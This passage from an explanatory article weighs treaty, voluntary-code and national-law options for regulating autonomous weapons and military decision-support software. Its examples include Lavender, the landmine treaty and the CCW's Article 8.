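A treaty without Russia would not have stopped the drones in Zaporizhzhia. It would probably also save fewer lives than the landmine treaty, because that treaty requires members to clear old mines, which can kill people for decades, and autonomous drones seldom leave a comparable danger behind. Deminers cleared 163 square kilometres and destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines in 2025, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026).

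On the other hand, treaty members would give up less than Finland did when it joined the landmine treaty. They could still attack soldiers with piloted drones and use autonomous weapons against tanks and radars. They would give up the most where jamming stops piloted drones, which is where armies most want autonomy. Governments near Russia may therefore hesitate to join, or join and later leave.

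Supporters could begin negotiations without Russia's consent. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) describes how a majority of the CCW's 128 parties, at least 65, can use Article 8 to call a conference to negotiate a protocol. In August, 66 parties were ready to negotiate, one more than the minimum. But some of them might not support a conference that Russia and the United States opposed, and even if a conference were called, it might not be able to adopt a protocol by vote.

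States could also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as Løvold urges after the failure in November. Supporters of a treaty disagree about whether to do this. South Africa wants negotiations but told the September meeting that moving them elsewhere could deepen divisions.

### The software it would leave out

The ICRC's proposed treaty would not have applied to the reported use of Lavender in Gaza or to the strike on the school in Minab. In both cases, some people approved the targets and others launched the weapons. Decision-support systems are probably used in far more attacks today than autonomous weapons that target people, so critics are right that the treaty would not address much of the current problem.

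A treaty might encourage armies to add a meaningless approval step. If it bans drones that attack people by themselves, a manufacturer could add a button and have one operator press it for 64 drones at once. In its 2024 submission, the ICRC says that human intervention should not include actions that "do not materially affect" how the weapon selects or attacks targets. Under that definition, pressing the button without looking at the targets would not count, and the drones would still be illegal.

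That clause could be one of the most useful in the treaty, but someone would have to judge whether approvals are genuine, perhaps by running exercises with planted mistakes. It still would not cover Lavender, because a program that only produces names is not a weapon, even if an officer spends very little time reviewing each name.

States could add decision-support systems to the treaty, but that would make agreement much harder. Armies use such software for tasks ranging from reading satellite images to planning fuel deliveries, so it would be hard to decide which functions the rules should cover. A ban would also go too far, since some of these tools may help protect civilians. Rules on testing, records and time for review would suit them better.

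### A voluntary code or national rules

A voluntary code could include such rules and might attract the United States, which favours non-binding norms. States could agree on a code faster than on a treaty and update it as the software changes. But a government can ignore a code without breaking the law. Dozens of states have endorsed the American political declaration of 2023, and no outside body checks whether they follow it.

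National rules can bind commanders directly, and a legislature can demand reports or cut off funding. But a government can change its own rules without anyone else's agreement, as when Trump ordered a rewrite of the Pentagon's directive. National rules also don't reassure a rival, who may not be able to see whether anyone follows them.

A treaty is harder to abandon. A member of the landmine treaty must give six months' notice, and if it is at war when the notice expires, it remains bound until the war ends. Ukraine could not leave as Finland did, so it announced that it was suspending the treaty during the war, which Landmine Monitor considers unlawful. The rule did not keep Ukraine in compliance, but it gave other governments clear legal grounds to object.

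The three approaches can also work together. Switzerland told the September meeting that it wanted a binding instrument but was open to combining it with non-binding parts. The binding part could contain the ban on weapons that hunt people, which is simple to state in a sentence. A code could cover error rates, testing methods and records for target-ranking software, where the details will change every year. National laws could then punish people who break the ban. The landmine treaty already requires its members to take such measures, including criminal penalties.
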